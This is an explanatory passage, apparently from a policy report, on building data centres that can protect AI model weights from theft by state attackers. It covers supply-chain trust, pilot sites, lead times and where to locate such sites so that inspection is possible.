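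### Data centres that can withstand state attackers

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Better security can't recover weights that a foreign intelligence service already has, so it has to be in place before a company trains a model that would be dangerous if stolen. Other safeguards in this section still help somewhat if they arrive late.

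Keeping the weights inside a few guarded sites also makes inspection easier, because inspectors can monitor everything the model does by watching those sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest that this may be the only chance to monitor how people use a model.

A company can tighten passwords and hire guards within weeks. Defending against the most capable states takes longer because the data centre's owner also has to make sure the equipment can be trusted. A data centre contains parts from many suppliers, and any of them could have introduced a weakness by accident or on a government's orders. Processors with open designs are easier to check, but they are far slower than the best AI chips. In an existing data centre, the owner would have to replace or isolate suspect parts while customers were using the machines, and vet people who already had access. A company that runs its model at many sites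 would also have to limit the weights to a few of them and delete the other copies.

Published lead times are vague. Scher and Thiergart, drawing on a 2024 RAND study of how to protect model weights, write that security against the most capable states could take many years. They expect that a data centre that rival governments both trust might take years of collaboration, in addition to any new construction.

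Building a pilot secure data centre early could shorten the wait for later ones, because much of the design and testing would already be done. Suppose design and testing take three years and construction takes two (both figures are invented). Without a pilot, the first secure site would open five years after the decision to build it. With a finished pilot, another could open in two, because the builders would already have a tested design and suppliers they trusted. If a warning came two years into the pilot, the first site would still be three years away. Even after a successful pilot, an order for ten sites might run into shortages of vetted staff or trusted parts that didn't arise when building one.

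The pilot should run a leading model for real users. A few secure servers holding nothing valuable could show that the security controls work, but not whether researchers can do their jobs under the restrictions or whether they start looking for ways around them. A large enough site can also hold the most dangerous model while the other sites are being built, which is more valuable than the lessons from a demonstration.

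A data centre on a military base would be easier to guard, but Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities because foreign inspectors would have trouble getting in. A government that may later want an international agreement should consider this before building.
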